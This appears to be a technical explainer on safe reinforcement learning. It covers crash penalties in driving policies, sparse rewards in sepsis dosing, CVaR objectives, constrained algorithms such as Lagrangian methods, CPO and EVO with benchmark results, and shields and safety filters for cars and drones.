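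There is a reasonable argument for small penalties. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 points for completing a route, while a collision subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. Crashing halfway scores about 49, so this reward fails Knox and colleagues' second check. But a complete route without violations earns the most, so the best possible policy is also a safe one. However, no trained policy is perfect, and among imperfect policies this reward can give a higher score to one that crashes more often but gets further along its routes.

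### Why a large penalty can stop the car from moving

Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that the policy would not lose points early in training for starting to drive. An untrained policy crashes constantly. If it crashes once per kilometre and each crash subtracts 484,000 points, every kilometre lowers its score, and the quickest way to raise it is to brake. A parked car collects no experience that could teach it to drive better. Knox and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, meaning every small change to the policy lowers the score even though a much better policy exists.

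Designers sometimes add a reward term to discourage the agent from standing still. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which gives a collision a weight of 200, subtracts 0.1 points at every step for this reason. In simulated crowds, *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) found that agents reached their goals reliably with a collision penalty of around 0.05, and that higher or lower penalties made navigation worse.

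A car can also stop for reasons unrelated to the collision penalty. Jaeger and colleagues trained PPO with an older reward that gave points for speed, position and heading. With larger training batches, the policy learned not to drive on many routes, because a stationary car still scored well on position and heading. In other runs, the policy waited at green lights because it could earn easy points for standing still when the lights turned red.

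In theory, a sufficiently large penalty can work as well as a strict rule. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) considers a rule that keeps the system out of any state from which it can no longer avoid failure. Without an entropy bonus, a large enough penalty leads to the same best policies as this rule. With the entropy bonus that SAC uses, the penalty makes the best policy only approximately safe. Both results describe the best policy, which training may not find. *CSPO* (2026) notes that penalty methods often need large penalties, which can make training updates noisier and policies overly cautious.

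Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well. Either could get the car moving, but as the policy becomes safer, it has fewer crashes to learn from.

### Too few crashes to learn from

Jaeger and colleagues trained their policy on 300 million samples. If each covers a tenth of a second, as is common in CARLA studies, and the car averages 30 km/h, that is about 250,000 km of driving. A policy as safe as the average human driver would crash, on average, once every 500,000 km.

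The updates would therefore contain almost no information about crashes. A batch of 16,384 samples covers about 14 km, so only one batch in 35,000 would include a crash, and the whole run has about 18,000 batches. The penalty contributes nothing to batches without a crash. If a crash does occur, the 484,000-point penalty outweighs everything else in its batch. Estimating the crash rate to within about 10% would take around 100 crashes, or 48 million km of driving.

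Near misses are more common than crashes, so penalising them gives the agent more frequent feedback. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes penalties based on time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if they continued as they were. These penalties are a form of shaping, and they can discourage a safe manoeuvre that passes close to another car.

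Developers can also stage dangerous situations in a simulator. The CARLA routes on which Jaeger and colleagues tested their policy contain between 5 and 21 such situations within one or two kilometres. Training on similar routes would produce many more crashes, but only of the kinds developers thought to include. It would also change the effective weight of the crash penalty, because the policy would meet danger far more often per kilometre than on a real road.

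### Late and misleading rewards in medicine

In medicine, the most important outcome often comes long after the decisions that influenced it. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL studies of sepsis and diabetes have mainly used patient mortality as the reward. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, changes quickly, so the reward comes only after many treatment decisions. Diabetes treatment can last for years, which makes informative rewards very sparse.

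The dosing controller makes 42 decisions during a patient's week in intensive care, but there is only one survival outcome. A patient may survive despite several bad doses or die despite good ones, so the outcome does not show which doses mattered. Perera and colleagues' sepsis dataset covers 19,711 patient stays, so a reward based on survival gives at most 19,711 signals for all the decisions.

Designers can add intermediate rewards, such as points for normal blood pressure, but Perera and colleagues warn that these need extensive expert input and often have unintended results. Suppose the controller earns one point for each four-hour period with blood pressure in range and loses 15 points if the patient dies. One patient's pressure stays in range for a week while the underlying infection gets worse, and the patient dies, for a score of 42 − 15 = 27. Another patient's pressure is in range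 for 20 of 24 periods, and the patient recovers and goes home after four days, for a score of 20. The death scores higher than the recovery, partly because a longer stay gives more chances to earn points. Intermediate rewards can also reflect how ill patients were before treatment.

*Smart Imitator* replaces the hand-written reward with one learned from clinical records. Its algorithm first separates clearly poor decisions from the rest, then learns a reward that reflects the difference in quality. Perera and colleagues estimate from recorded data, not from treating patients, that the resulting sepsis policy would reduce mortality by 19.6% compared with the best alternative they tested. Designers still have to set the criteria for a poor decision by hand, using clinical judgement. Knox and colleagues object more generally that designers have no obvious way to check a learned reward without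 already knowing the correct one.

### Optimising for the worst outcomes

Risk-sensitive objectives are the best reply to the problem of averages. Instead of the mean return, they give special weight to bad episodes. The most common is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du

Here F⁻¹(u) is the return that separates the worst fraction u of episodes from the rest. With α = 1%, the algorithm maximises the average return of the worst 1% of episodes and ignores the other 99%.

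Suppose a crash scores −1,000 points. A fast policy earns 12 points on a normal trip and crashes on one trip in 1,000, while a careful policy earns 10 and crashes on one in 100,000. Their mean returns are about 11 and 10, so an algorithm that maximises mean return selects the fast policy. A risk-sensitive algorithm can instead maximise CVaR, which here is the mean return over a policy's worst 1% of trips. One in ten of those trips is a crash for the fast policy, so its CVaR is about −89. The careful policy's CVaR is about 9, so the risk-sensitive algorithm selects the careful policy.

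For crashes rarer than α, this works much like multiplying the penalty by 1/α. If a successful trip is 10 km long and earns 10 points, using the worst 1% (α = 0.01) raises the break-even point from about 1,000 km per crash to about 100,000 km. A car at the new break-even point would still crash nearly five times as often as the average human driver.

CVaR also makes early learning harder. If an untrained policy crashes on half its trips, the worst 1% of those trips are all crashes. They are still all crashes when the crash rate falls to 2%, so the objective does not improve, and a parked car still scores better. Developers can begin with the ordinary average and gradually reduce α, much as Knox and colleagues suggest raising the collision weight.

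Optimising CVaR requires more information than the average return. *Distributional RL* provides it by learning how likely each possible return is for each action. This does not make a policy cautious by itself, since many distributional algorithms still select the action with the highest mean. One of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined used distributional RL with a reward that subtracted 10 points for a collision. They calculated that crashing halfway scored 674, compared with zero for not driving. Optimising CVaR would still favour crashing over not driving, because even if every trip ended in such a crash, the worst 1% would score well above zero.

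An algorithm can also miss rare disasters because of how it represents the distribution of returns. Some algorithms store a fixed set of quantiles, each the return below which a given fraction of outcomes falls. With 50 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest typically marks the worst 1%. The fast policy crashes on only 0.1% of trips, so the correct value for that quantile is 12 points and the estimate leaves out the crash. A distributional version of SAC fits a bell curve instead. For the fast policy, that curve would put the average return over the worst 0.1% of trips at about −97, when the true value is −1,000.

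Maximising CVaR finds the best available tail, but it sets no limit on how bad that tail may be. A designer could turn CVaR into a constraint by requiring it to stay above a chosen level. Even then, the estimate depends on bad outcomes appearing in the data. If a drug caused a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a dataset the size of Perera and colleagues' would have a 14% chance of containing no cases, even if every patient had received the drug. An algorithm trained on a dataset with no cases would have no evidence of the reaction, whatever α the designer chose.

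## What do constrained algorithms promise, and do they keep it?

Constrained algorithms are designed to keep average cost under a limit that the designer sets. For most of them, the theory covers only the policy that training converges to. In recent benchmarks, the better ones finish with an average close to the limit but exceed it for much of training. Even when the average is below the limit, a few episodes can be very harmful.

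### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c_t at each step, and a limit d, to an ordinary decision problem. A policy's expected cost is

J_C(π) = E[ c_0 + γ c_1 + γ² c_2 + … ]

and the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. For the dosing controller, J could count the periods with blood pressure in range and J_C the dangerous drops. Unlike with a penalty, extra reward cannot pay for cost above the limit. If the problem is small and its dynamics are known, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. With a neural network and unknown dynamics, the algorithm has to estimate both quantities from experience.

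J_C averages over the starting states, so the controller could meet its limit on dangerous drops by keeping stable patients well below it while the sickest exceed it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for constrained algorithms, defines a stricter problem in which the limit must hold from every starting state, but its experiments still measure an average over episodes.

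J_C also averages over episodes, so a policy can meet the limit even if a few episodes go very badly. Suppose the limit is 25, and a policy has a cost of 0 in 95 episodes out of 100 and 480 in the other five. Its average cost is 24, so it counts as safe. A policy with a cost of 26 in every episode counts as unsafe, although the first policy's bad episodes have about 18 times that cost.

### Lagrangian methods

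Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price. They maximise

J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the *multiplier*, is the number of reward points that one unit of cost subtracts. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its average cost.
2. Update the policy to increase the expression above, using PPO or another standard algorithm.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d)), where α is a learning rate.

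The penalty per unit of cost therefore rises while cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, replacing a penalty set by hand. In one experiment with fixed penalties in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a simulated four-legged robot incurred massive costs when each unit of cost subtracted 1 point, and never learned to earn any reward when each unit subtracted 5.

The method's weakness is delay. Suppose the limit is 25, α is 0.01, and a multiplier of λ = 3 would hold the policy's cost at the limit. Training starts with λ = 0 and a cost of 75, so each update adds 0.5 to λ. If the policy takes ten updates to change its behaviour, λ reaches 5. The policy then becomes too cautious, and its cost drops to 5. Now λ falls by only 0.2 per update, so it takes another ten updates to get back to 3, and it keeps falling until the cost rises above 25 again.

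Learning a new skill can have the same effect. In another run of the four-legged robot, a Lagrangian method kept cost roughly within the limit for about 350 updates. Then the robot learned to run, and its cost jumped faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in simpler tasks but could also greatly reduce reward.

Control engineers know this problem well. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the standard multiplier is an *integral* controller, one that responds only to the accumulated error. A PID controller adds two terms:

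λ = max(0, K_p e + K_i Σe + K_d Δe), where e = J_C − d

The first term responds to the current error, so it disappears as soon as cost returns to the limit. The middle term is the standard multiplier. The last term responds to how fast the error is changing, so the penalty weight can start rising while cost is still below the limit. The designer must choose the three gains K_p, K_i and K_d, and Zhang and colleagues argue that values tuned for one task rarely work well on another.

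*Constrained Policy Optimization* notes that methods of this kind assure the limit only at convergence.

### CPO and its worst-case bound

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm that paper introduced, aims to respect the limit at every update. It extends TRPO by adding a condition on predicted cost:

J_C(π_old) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

Here A_C is the *cost advantage*, the advantage calculated from cost instead of reward. Each update works as follows:

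1. Run the current policy, then estimate its cost and how small changes to the network would affect reward and cost.
2. Find the change that most increases predicted reward while keeping predicted cost under the limit and the average KL divergence under δ.
3. If no permitted change would bring cost back under the limit, ignore reward and take the step that reduces cost fastest.
4. Shrink the step until the estimates from the batch satisfy both conditions.

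As in TRPO, the prediction relies on the states that the old policy visited. CPO's theorem limits the resulting error:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The second term has the same form as the bound on how much return a TRPO update can lose.

With typical values it is enormous. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 1, the permitted excess is

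0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400

With a limit of 25, the theorem guarantees only that expected cost will stay below about 1,425. If each step can cost at most 1, this bound is uninformative, because no policy could exceed a discounted total of 100. Reducing the excess over the limit to 1 would require making δ two million times smaller, about 0.000000005.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* also derives an update that would satisfy the limit exactly. As with TRPO, that update takes steps too small to be practical, so the algorithm uses a looser version and works from sampled estimates.

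CPO did much better in experiments than the bound suggests. On simulated robots that had to stay inside a zone or avoid bombs, it usually brought cost close to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. Part of this success came from a safety margin used in most tasks, which added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost that CPO limited. Without the margin, CPO came close to the true limit but met it less reliably.

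### Four other approaches

FOCOPS also limits how far each update can move the policy. It first solves for the best constrained policy, ignoring whether the neural network can represent it, and then moves the network towards that solution (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

P3O is PPO with a penalty that grows while the policy violates its cost limit. CRAX's version multiplies the penalty coefficient by 1.1 when cost exceeds the limit and by 0.9 otherwise, up to a maximum.

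CRPO, which has no multiplier, takes a step that increases reward when estimated cost is within the limit and a step that reduces cost otherwise.

Sauté RL gives the policy the safety budget remaining in the current episode as an extra input and applies a penalty when the budget runs out. Its 2022 paper describes the aim as "almost surely safe" learning, which is much stricter than a limit on the average.

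### Final policies in CRAX

CRAX compares these methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one, a small robot travels between goals while avoiding hazards. In others, a humanoid must obey a speed limit or crouch under a low ceiling, and a six-legged robot must walk without putting certain feet down. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm for 500 million steps with ten random seeds, then measured the final policy over 128 episodes. They called a policy safe on a task if its average cost was below 25.

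The table covers all 24 combinations of task and difficulty. Its last column comes from comparing the published average costs with the limit.

| Algorithm | Safe final policy | Highest reward among safe policies | Largest excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12% | 2 tasks | 1,220 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 | 393 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 | 0.3 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 79% | 1 | 1.5 |
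| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 | 7.5 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 | 4.0 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 | 11.3 |
| Sauté | 25% | 1 | 456 |

The percentages alone are misleading because they don't show how far a method exceeded the limit. The PID version failed on five tasks, but its average cost was never above 26.5. Sauté failed on 18, and its average cost on one of them was 480. Most constrained methods target the limit itself, so small errors put some of them just above it. A designer who needs an average below 25 could set the limit at 20.

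PPO-Lagrangian had the best safety record, but its reward was often low. On the hardest version of the goal task, its reward was 7, while P3O reached 56 and also stayed within the limit. On the hardest reaching task, its reward was 18.5, compared with 125.4 for FOCOPS. Some policies were safe only because they did almost nothing. At the highest difficulty, the six-legged robot had to keep four of its feet off the ground, and every method that satisfied the limit had a reward of 0.1 or less, compared with 15.6 for plain PPO.

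Some of the lost reward was due to the algorithms' settings rather than the safety constraint. Reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the easiest block-pushing task from 25 to 81, with cost still just under the limit. Sauté's results also depended heavily on its settings. It ignored the limit when the discount on its budget was lower, and raising the discount made it meet the limit but mostly earn little or no reward.

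For the Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS, such choices affected final cost much less than they affected reward. This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' criticism of PID controllers, though cost could still have swung widely earlier in training.

All of these results used measurements such as joint positions and distances to obstacles. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS from small camera images. On five of the eight tasks, no method, including unconstrained PPO, learned anything useful. On the other three, every method earned less reward than it had with measurements, and the constrained ones did not reliably stay within the limit. Views from an outside camera gave worse results than views from the robot. A camera-based driving policy would therefore need its own evidence, even if the same algorithm had met its limit with exact measurements.

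Constraints outside robotics can look different. Tomilin and colleagues list SafeOR-Gym, a 2025 benchmark built on operations research, the field that studies problems such as scheduling and allocating scarce resources. A constraint there might concern storage space or machine capacity instead of distance from an obstacle. SafeOR-Gym also limits expected total cost, so it has the same averaging problem. Success with CRAX's robots is weak evidence of success on such problems, and CRAX contains no medical or traffic tasks either.

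### Violations during training

A final score doesn't show how much harm occurred during training. In CRAX's humanoid speed task, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and P3O all finished within the limit after exceeding it earlier. P3O's average overshoot over the whole run was larger than the limit itself, which was 25. The PID version violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either violated it, as expected from its design.

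Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce these swings further with *active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC). When updating the multiplier, their method starts with a temporary limit equal to the policy's current cost and lowers it smoothly to the real limit, so that a large initial gap between the cost and the limit does not make the multiplier jump. It also estimates how much noise and the changing policy contribute to the change in cost, and corrects the multiplier accordingly.

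The main measure is the *violation rate*, the proportion of training in which cost exceeded the limit. The table gives average rates for two simulated tasks: pushing an object with a car and driving a racing car to a goal.

| Underlying algorithm | Pushing: standard / PID / ADRC | Racing: standard / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% / 62% / 42% | 81% / 72% / 47% |
| TRPO | 55% / 45% / 29% | 64% / 49% / 34% |
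| DDPG | 66% / 52% / 47% | 71% / 72% / 68% |
| TD3 | 81% / 70% / 41% | 75% / 73% / 71% |

A violation rate should be read alongside the size of the violations. A method that held average cost exactly at the limit, with random variation equally likely in either direction, would have a violation rate of about 50% whether each overshoot was 1 or 100. For PPO on the racing task, ADRC also reduced the average violation from 31 to 12. The improvement with DDPG and TD3 on that task was small, and results for PPO varied widely between runs.

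Even the lowest rate in the table, 29%, would be hard to accept if the dosing controller were learning on patients. The temporary limit also permits violations early in training by design, which makes sense in a simulator but would need a separate justification with real patients.

Final policies can also violate the limit often. On a simulated swimming task, PPO with a PID multiplier ended with an average cost of 22.4, below the limit of 25 that these benchmarks commonly use, but its violation rate was 28%. ADRC halved the rate to 14% but earned slightly less reward.

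Studies of this kind also need to repeat training with enough random seeds. Tomilin and colleagues found that with three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for a final score extended about 40% to either side of the mean. Five seeds reduced this to 22%, and adding more helped less. Zhang and colleagues used five seeds for their training curves.

### Limits on the worst episodes

Several recent methods replace the limit on average cost with one that reflects the worst episodes. The simplest version limits a *quantile*, requiring for example that 99% of episodes cost less than 25. This would rule out the earlier policy that cost 480 in five episodes out of 100, but a 95% requirement would accept it, because 95% of its episodes cost nothing.

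The algorithm must also estimate the quantile from episodes that rarely occur. Gao and colleagues' extreme value policy optimization (EVO) uses a result from statistics that says values far above a high threshold tend to follow a particular family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. EVO takes average cost as its threshold, fits such a curve to the episodes above it, and reads off a margin q. It then requires

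J_C + q ≤ d

This resembles CPO with a safety margin that grows when the bad episodes get worse. EVO gets more examples of bad episodes by reusing episodes from earlier policies, weighted by how likely the current policy is to take the same actions. It also learns from extreme episodes more often than from ordinary ones.

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on simulated navigation and movement tasks, using six seeds and a cost limit of 25. They report that it quickly reached the permitted range and stayed there, with returns similar to CPO's. They describe this as "zero constraint violations", but their training curves show average cost, so individual episodes could still have exceeded the limit.

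EVO's theorem also applies to the average, guaranteeing that the updated policy's *expected* cost meets the limit if the margin is large enough. The margin has to cover the same worst-case error as in CPO's bound. With the values used earlier and the largest policy change they allow, the margin would be about 1,400, and no policy could meet a limit of 25 with that much added.

Small samples are another difficulty. EVO's main comparison used 20 samples to fit the curve. If 5% of episodes are disastrous and the samples are independent, a fresh set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none. Reusing old episodes helps only if earlier policies ran into the same kind of disaster.

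Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, argue that fitting the tail is too fragile while the policy keeps changing. They share the objection to averages, which they call "expectation myopia", but compare the whole distribution of episode costs with a reference that the designer specifies in advance. The reference might say that most episodes should cost nothing, some should use part of the budget, and at most 1% should exceed it. A measure called the kernelised Stein discrepancy then gives the distance between the observed costs and this reference, which leads to a bound of the form

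risk of the policy ≤ risk of the reference + constant × distance

If the bound is within the permitted risk, SteinGate updates the policy to increase reward. If not, it ignores reward and reduces cost until the bound is acceptable again. Chemingui and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the size of each update, improving the policy keeps the risk within the permitted limit with high probability. In simulated control tasks, they report fewer and less severe violations during training than with methods based on averages or fitted tails, with competitive reward.

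SteinGate gets this stability by discarding how far each episode exceeds the limit. It divides the episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1, so with a limit of 25, episodes costing 26 and 480 both get a value of 1. That is reasonable if all violations are equally unacceptable. For the dosing controller, though, exceeding the limit by one dangerous drop is much less serious than exceeding it by 20, so the designer would need a separate cost for severe cases.

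A limit on total cost also gives little warning before harm occurs. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres away has not yet incurred any collision cost. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second each second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so the crash is already unavoidable. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, train a function F to represent this kind of danger:

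F(x) = s(x) + γ (1 − s(x)) E[F(x′)]

Here s(x) measures how unsafe the current state is, from 0 to 1, and x′ is the next state. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the car would hit the wall after about 14 steps. With a crash counted as 1 and γ = 0.99, F is already about 0.87. F would be zero if the policy were certain to stop in time.

When an update that raises reward would also increase the danger measure F, the algorithm removes the conflicting part so that reward rises and F falls. Hao and colleagues prove that this works if the steps are small enough and the gradients are exact, but in practice the gradients have to be estimated. In a simulated emergency-braking problem, the resulting policy avoided violations from every starting state they evaluated, and its performance was on average within 1.05% of the best possible.

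CPO's recovery step and SteinGate's recovery mode only change how training adjusts the policy, and do not give the trained policy a fallback. After training, neither the multiplier nor the cost estimates are used to choose actions. Sauté is a partial exception, since its policy still receives the remaining budget as an input and can become more cautious as costs add up. None of these algorithms includes a way to recognise a patient unlike those it trained on, or to call a doctor when its estimates are wrong. Enforcing a limit at each step requires something that checks every action before the system carries it out.

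## What can shields and backup controllers guarantee?

A *shield*, which control engineers call a *safety filter*, checks each action before the system carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that it cannot show to be safe. If its model of the danger is correct, a shield can keep a system out of dangerous states altogether, even during training, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost. If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies, and the shield may give no warning.

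### How a shield works

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article in Communications of the ACM, explains the method with a delivery drone that flies between buildings in gusty wind. Engineers build and use the shield in five steps:

1. Model the part of the world that matters for safety. The drone's position and the wind matter, but the temperature and the delivery address do not.
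2. Mark every collision as an unsafe state.
3. Work backwards from there. A state is dangerous if, whatever the drone does, the wind could push it into a state that is already marked. Repeat until there are no new states to mark.
4. Keep the unmarked states as the *safe set*. From each of them, at least one action keeps the drone inside the set whatever the wind does.
5. In flight, permit an action only if all its possible results lie in the safe set.

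The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, which grows quickly with the number of variables. Current methods can handle billions of states, and ten variables with ten levels each already make ten billion.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a formula gives the safe set directly. If the car travels at speed v, its brakes respond after a delay τ, and they slow it at a rate b, then it needs a distance of

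vτ + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², this is 10 + 33 = 43 m. Suppose the shield checks the policy's action every half second. With the obstacle 60 m ahead, the policy proposes to hold its speed. The car would then be 50 m away at the next check, which is enough room to stop, so the shield permits it. At 50 m the same proposal would leave only 40 m. The shield brakes instead, and the car stops about 7 m short of the obstacle.

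On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the car needs 77 m to stop. A shield designed for a dry road still waits until the obstacle is 50 m away before intervening, so the car hits it at about 46 km/h. The shield's proof is correct, but it assumes more grip than the wet road provides.

The designer could assume braking of 3 m/s² everywhere, but the car would then brake at 77 m on dry roads too. It would still fail on ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s² and needs 210 m. The car could also compare its actual braking with the model's prediction and switch to a more cautious model when they differ. In this example, it would detect the difference only once it had already started braking too late.

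### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three methods that shields use to handle an unsafe action. Suppose the two highest of the dosing controller's five dose levels are unsafe for a particular patient, and the policy prefers level 5.

| Method | What the shield does | Dose given | Main difficulty |
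|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses | The policy's favourite among levels 1 to 3 | The shield must identify the safe actions in advance |
| Replacement | Substitutes a random safe action or a backup controller's action | Level 2, if that is the standard protocol | The new action may have little to do with what the policy was trying to achieve |
| Projection | Substitutes the nearest safe action | Level 3 | "Nearest" needs a meaning, which a choice between two drugs may not have |

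Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a four-rotor drone, using five RL algorithms. All three kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average, even though it is comparatively simple to build. With a backup controller, it also does not have to calculate every safe action before the next decision. Engineers know the physics of both tasks well, so the comparison is better evidence about which correction helps learning than about safety in a hospital or in traffic.

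A shield's corrections affect learning because the system carries out a different action from the one the policy proposed. If the policy proposes dose level 5 but the patient receives level 2 and does well, the algorithm may credit level 5 with the good result. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield chose. Krasowski and colleagues found that performance also improved when they subtracted a penalty each time the shield intervened. Without one of these measures, training does not teach the policy to stop proposing dangerous doses, and a developer who later removed the shield would expose patients to them.

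### Barrier functions, predictive filters and Simplex

For continuous quantities such as speed, engineers often describe the safe set with a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input, then h is a *control barrier function* when some available input always satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

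The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. Under this condition, h can decrease at a rate of at most α times its current value. Therefore, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt) and never becomes negative.

For the car, ignoring the delay in the brakes, h can be the spare distance d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the obstacle. The condition then limits the acceleration u to

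u ≤ b (αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and α = 1 per second, a car with 20 m to spare may hold its speed. With 10 m to spare, it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and with nothing to spare, it must brake at the full 6 m/s². At each moment, the filter selects the permitted input closest to the one the policy proposed, which is a form of projection. The car slows gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment, but the method requires finding a suitable h first.

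At each step, a *predictive filter* simulates the proposed action followed by a stopping plan, which avoids calculating the whole safe set. If the simulated car stops without a collision, the filter permits the action and stores the plan. Otherwise, it carries out the plan it stored at the previous step. As long as the car starts with a feasible plan and behaves as the model predicts, it always has one. However, the filter can be too strict. If its only stopping plan is to brake in a straight line, it will reject an action that would have been safe with a small turn of the wheel.

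*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) names the older *Simplex* design as one of the ideas behind shielding. In Simplex, an advanced but unverified controller normally runs the system, while a simpler, verified one is ready to take over. A switch monitors the state and hands over control before the system leaves the region from which the simpler controller can recover.

The safety proof for a Simplex system covers only the backup controller and the switch, so developers can retrain the advanced controller without redoing the proof. For the dosing controller, the backup could be the hospital's standard protocol.

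### Shields in driving simulators

In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) tested shields in two driving simulators. In one test, set in CARLA, two cars approached an intersection without signals, and the shield received the other car's position up to 1.5 seconds late. The shield's model covered distances up to 100 m in steps of 2 m and speeds up to 20 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, giving about 1.15 million combinations for the two cars.

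A shield that receives late information has to allow for everything the other car could have done in the meantime, so the shield intervened earlier as the delay increased. Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds without a delay and 167 seconds with the longest one. No collisions occurred in any of the scenarios, even though Cano Córdoba had made CARLA's standard driving program more reckless for the test. The shield's guarantee does not depend on what proposes the actions, so it matters little that this program was not an RL policy.

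The result depends more on the model. Cano Córdoba deliberately underestimated the car's braking, setting it at 2 m/s². That would cover the wet road in the earlier example, but the car must then allow 100 m to brake from 20 m/s. The model also assumed that the other car could not speed up or slow down by more than 2 m/s², though a real driver can brake three times as hard. In a second test, at a pedestrian crossing, the model assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, but a running child is faster than that.

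Rounding errors in the model sometimes put the car in states where the shield had no safe action. No collision followed, but Cano Córdoba notes that the shield's behaviour outside its model is undefined. A shield therefore needs its own fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a preset action, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available.

In Cano Córdoba's other simulator, an RL controller followed a planned route through a car park with pedestrians. This time the shield used probabilities, permitting an action if its chance of avoiding a collision over a fixed number of steps was at least a set fraction of the best available action's chance. This standard is relative, so if the fraction were 90% and the best action had a 60% chance of avoiding a collision, the shield would accept an action with a 54% chance.

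The experiment compared the shield with automatic emergency braking, which many production cars have, in 20 random arrangements of pedestrians lasting 20 seconds each.

| Average over the 20 arrangements | Emergency braking only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
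| Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |

The shield gave a smoother ride at a similar distance from pedestrians, but the differences in jerk are no larger than the variation between arrangements. The thesis gives no collision counts, so these results are not evidence that the shield prevents more crashes.

The system in the car park also ran a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian. In theory, one shield could require the car to accelerate while another required it to brake, leaving no permitted action. This never happened in the experiments, because braking hard is nearly always safe at parking speeds, though often not on a motorway.

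### Shields without a full model

A shield that allows no risk may block every action, so many shields accept a small risk. They permit an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. In one of the survey's drone demonstrations, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step. Shields that accepted a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps led to faster learning and higher reward than a zero-risk shield or no shield.

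A risk threshold applied separately to each step doesn't limit the total risk over an episode. If passing close to a cyclist carries a 1% risk of a crash and the threshold is 1%, the shield permits every such pass, however many there are.

Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, addresses this with a risk budget for the whole episode. If the total budget is 5% and a patient's stay has 42 decisions, each decision could get about 0.12%. The method trains a *task policy* to earn reward and a *backup policy* to avoid harm. It permits the task policy's action only if taking it and then following the backup policy would keep the risk within that decision's budget. Otherwise the backup policy acts. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk stays within the episode's budget if the backup policy is safe enough at the start and the risk estimates are correct.

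How RECREG obtains those estimates depends on what the designer knows:

- With known dynamics, it calculates them exactly, and the guarantee holds from the beginning of training.
- With unknown dynamics, it can learn a model by counting what follows each action in each state. The guarantee holds with high probability once the counts are large enough.
- It can also learn the risks directly, without a model. In that case the theory promises safety only once learning has converged.

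The required counts are very large. The theorem asks for a number of trials of every action in every state that grows with

(H/ε)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the number of steps within which a danger becomes apparent, ε is slightly below the risk allowed per step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance of error. For the dosing controller, take 1,000 patient states, five doses, H = 10, ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%. The result is about 1.3 trillion trials of each dose in each state, leaving out a constant factor. Worst-case bounds like this usually exceed what a system needs in practice, but a smaller number would not remove the main difficulty, which is that the trials include the dangerous doses.

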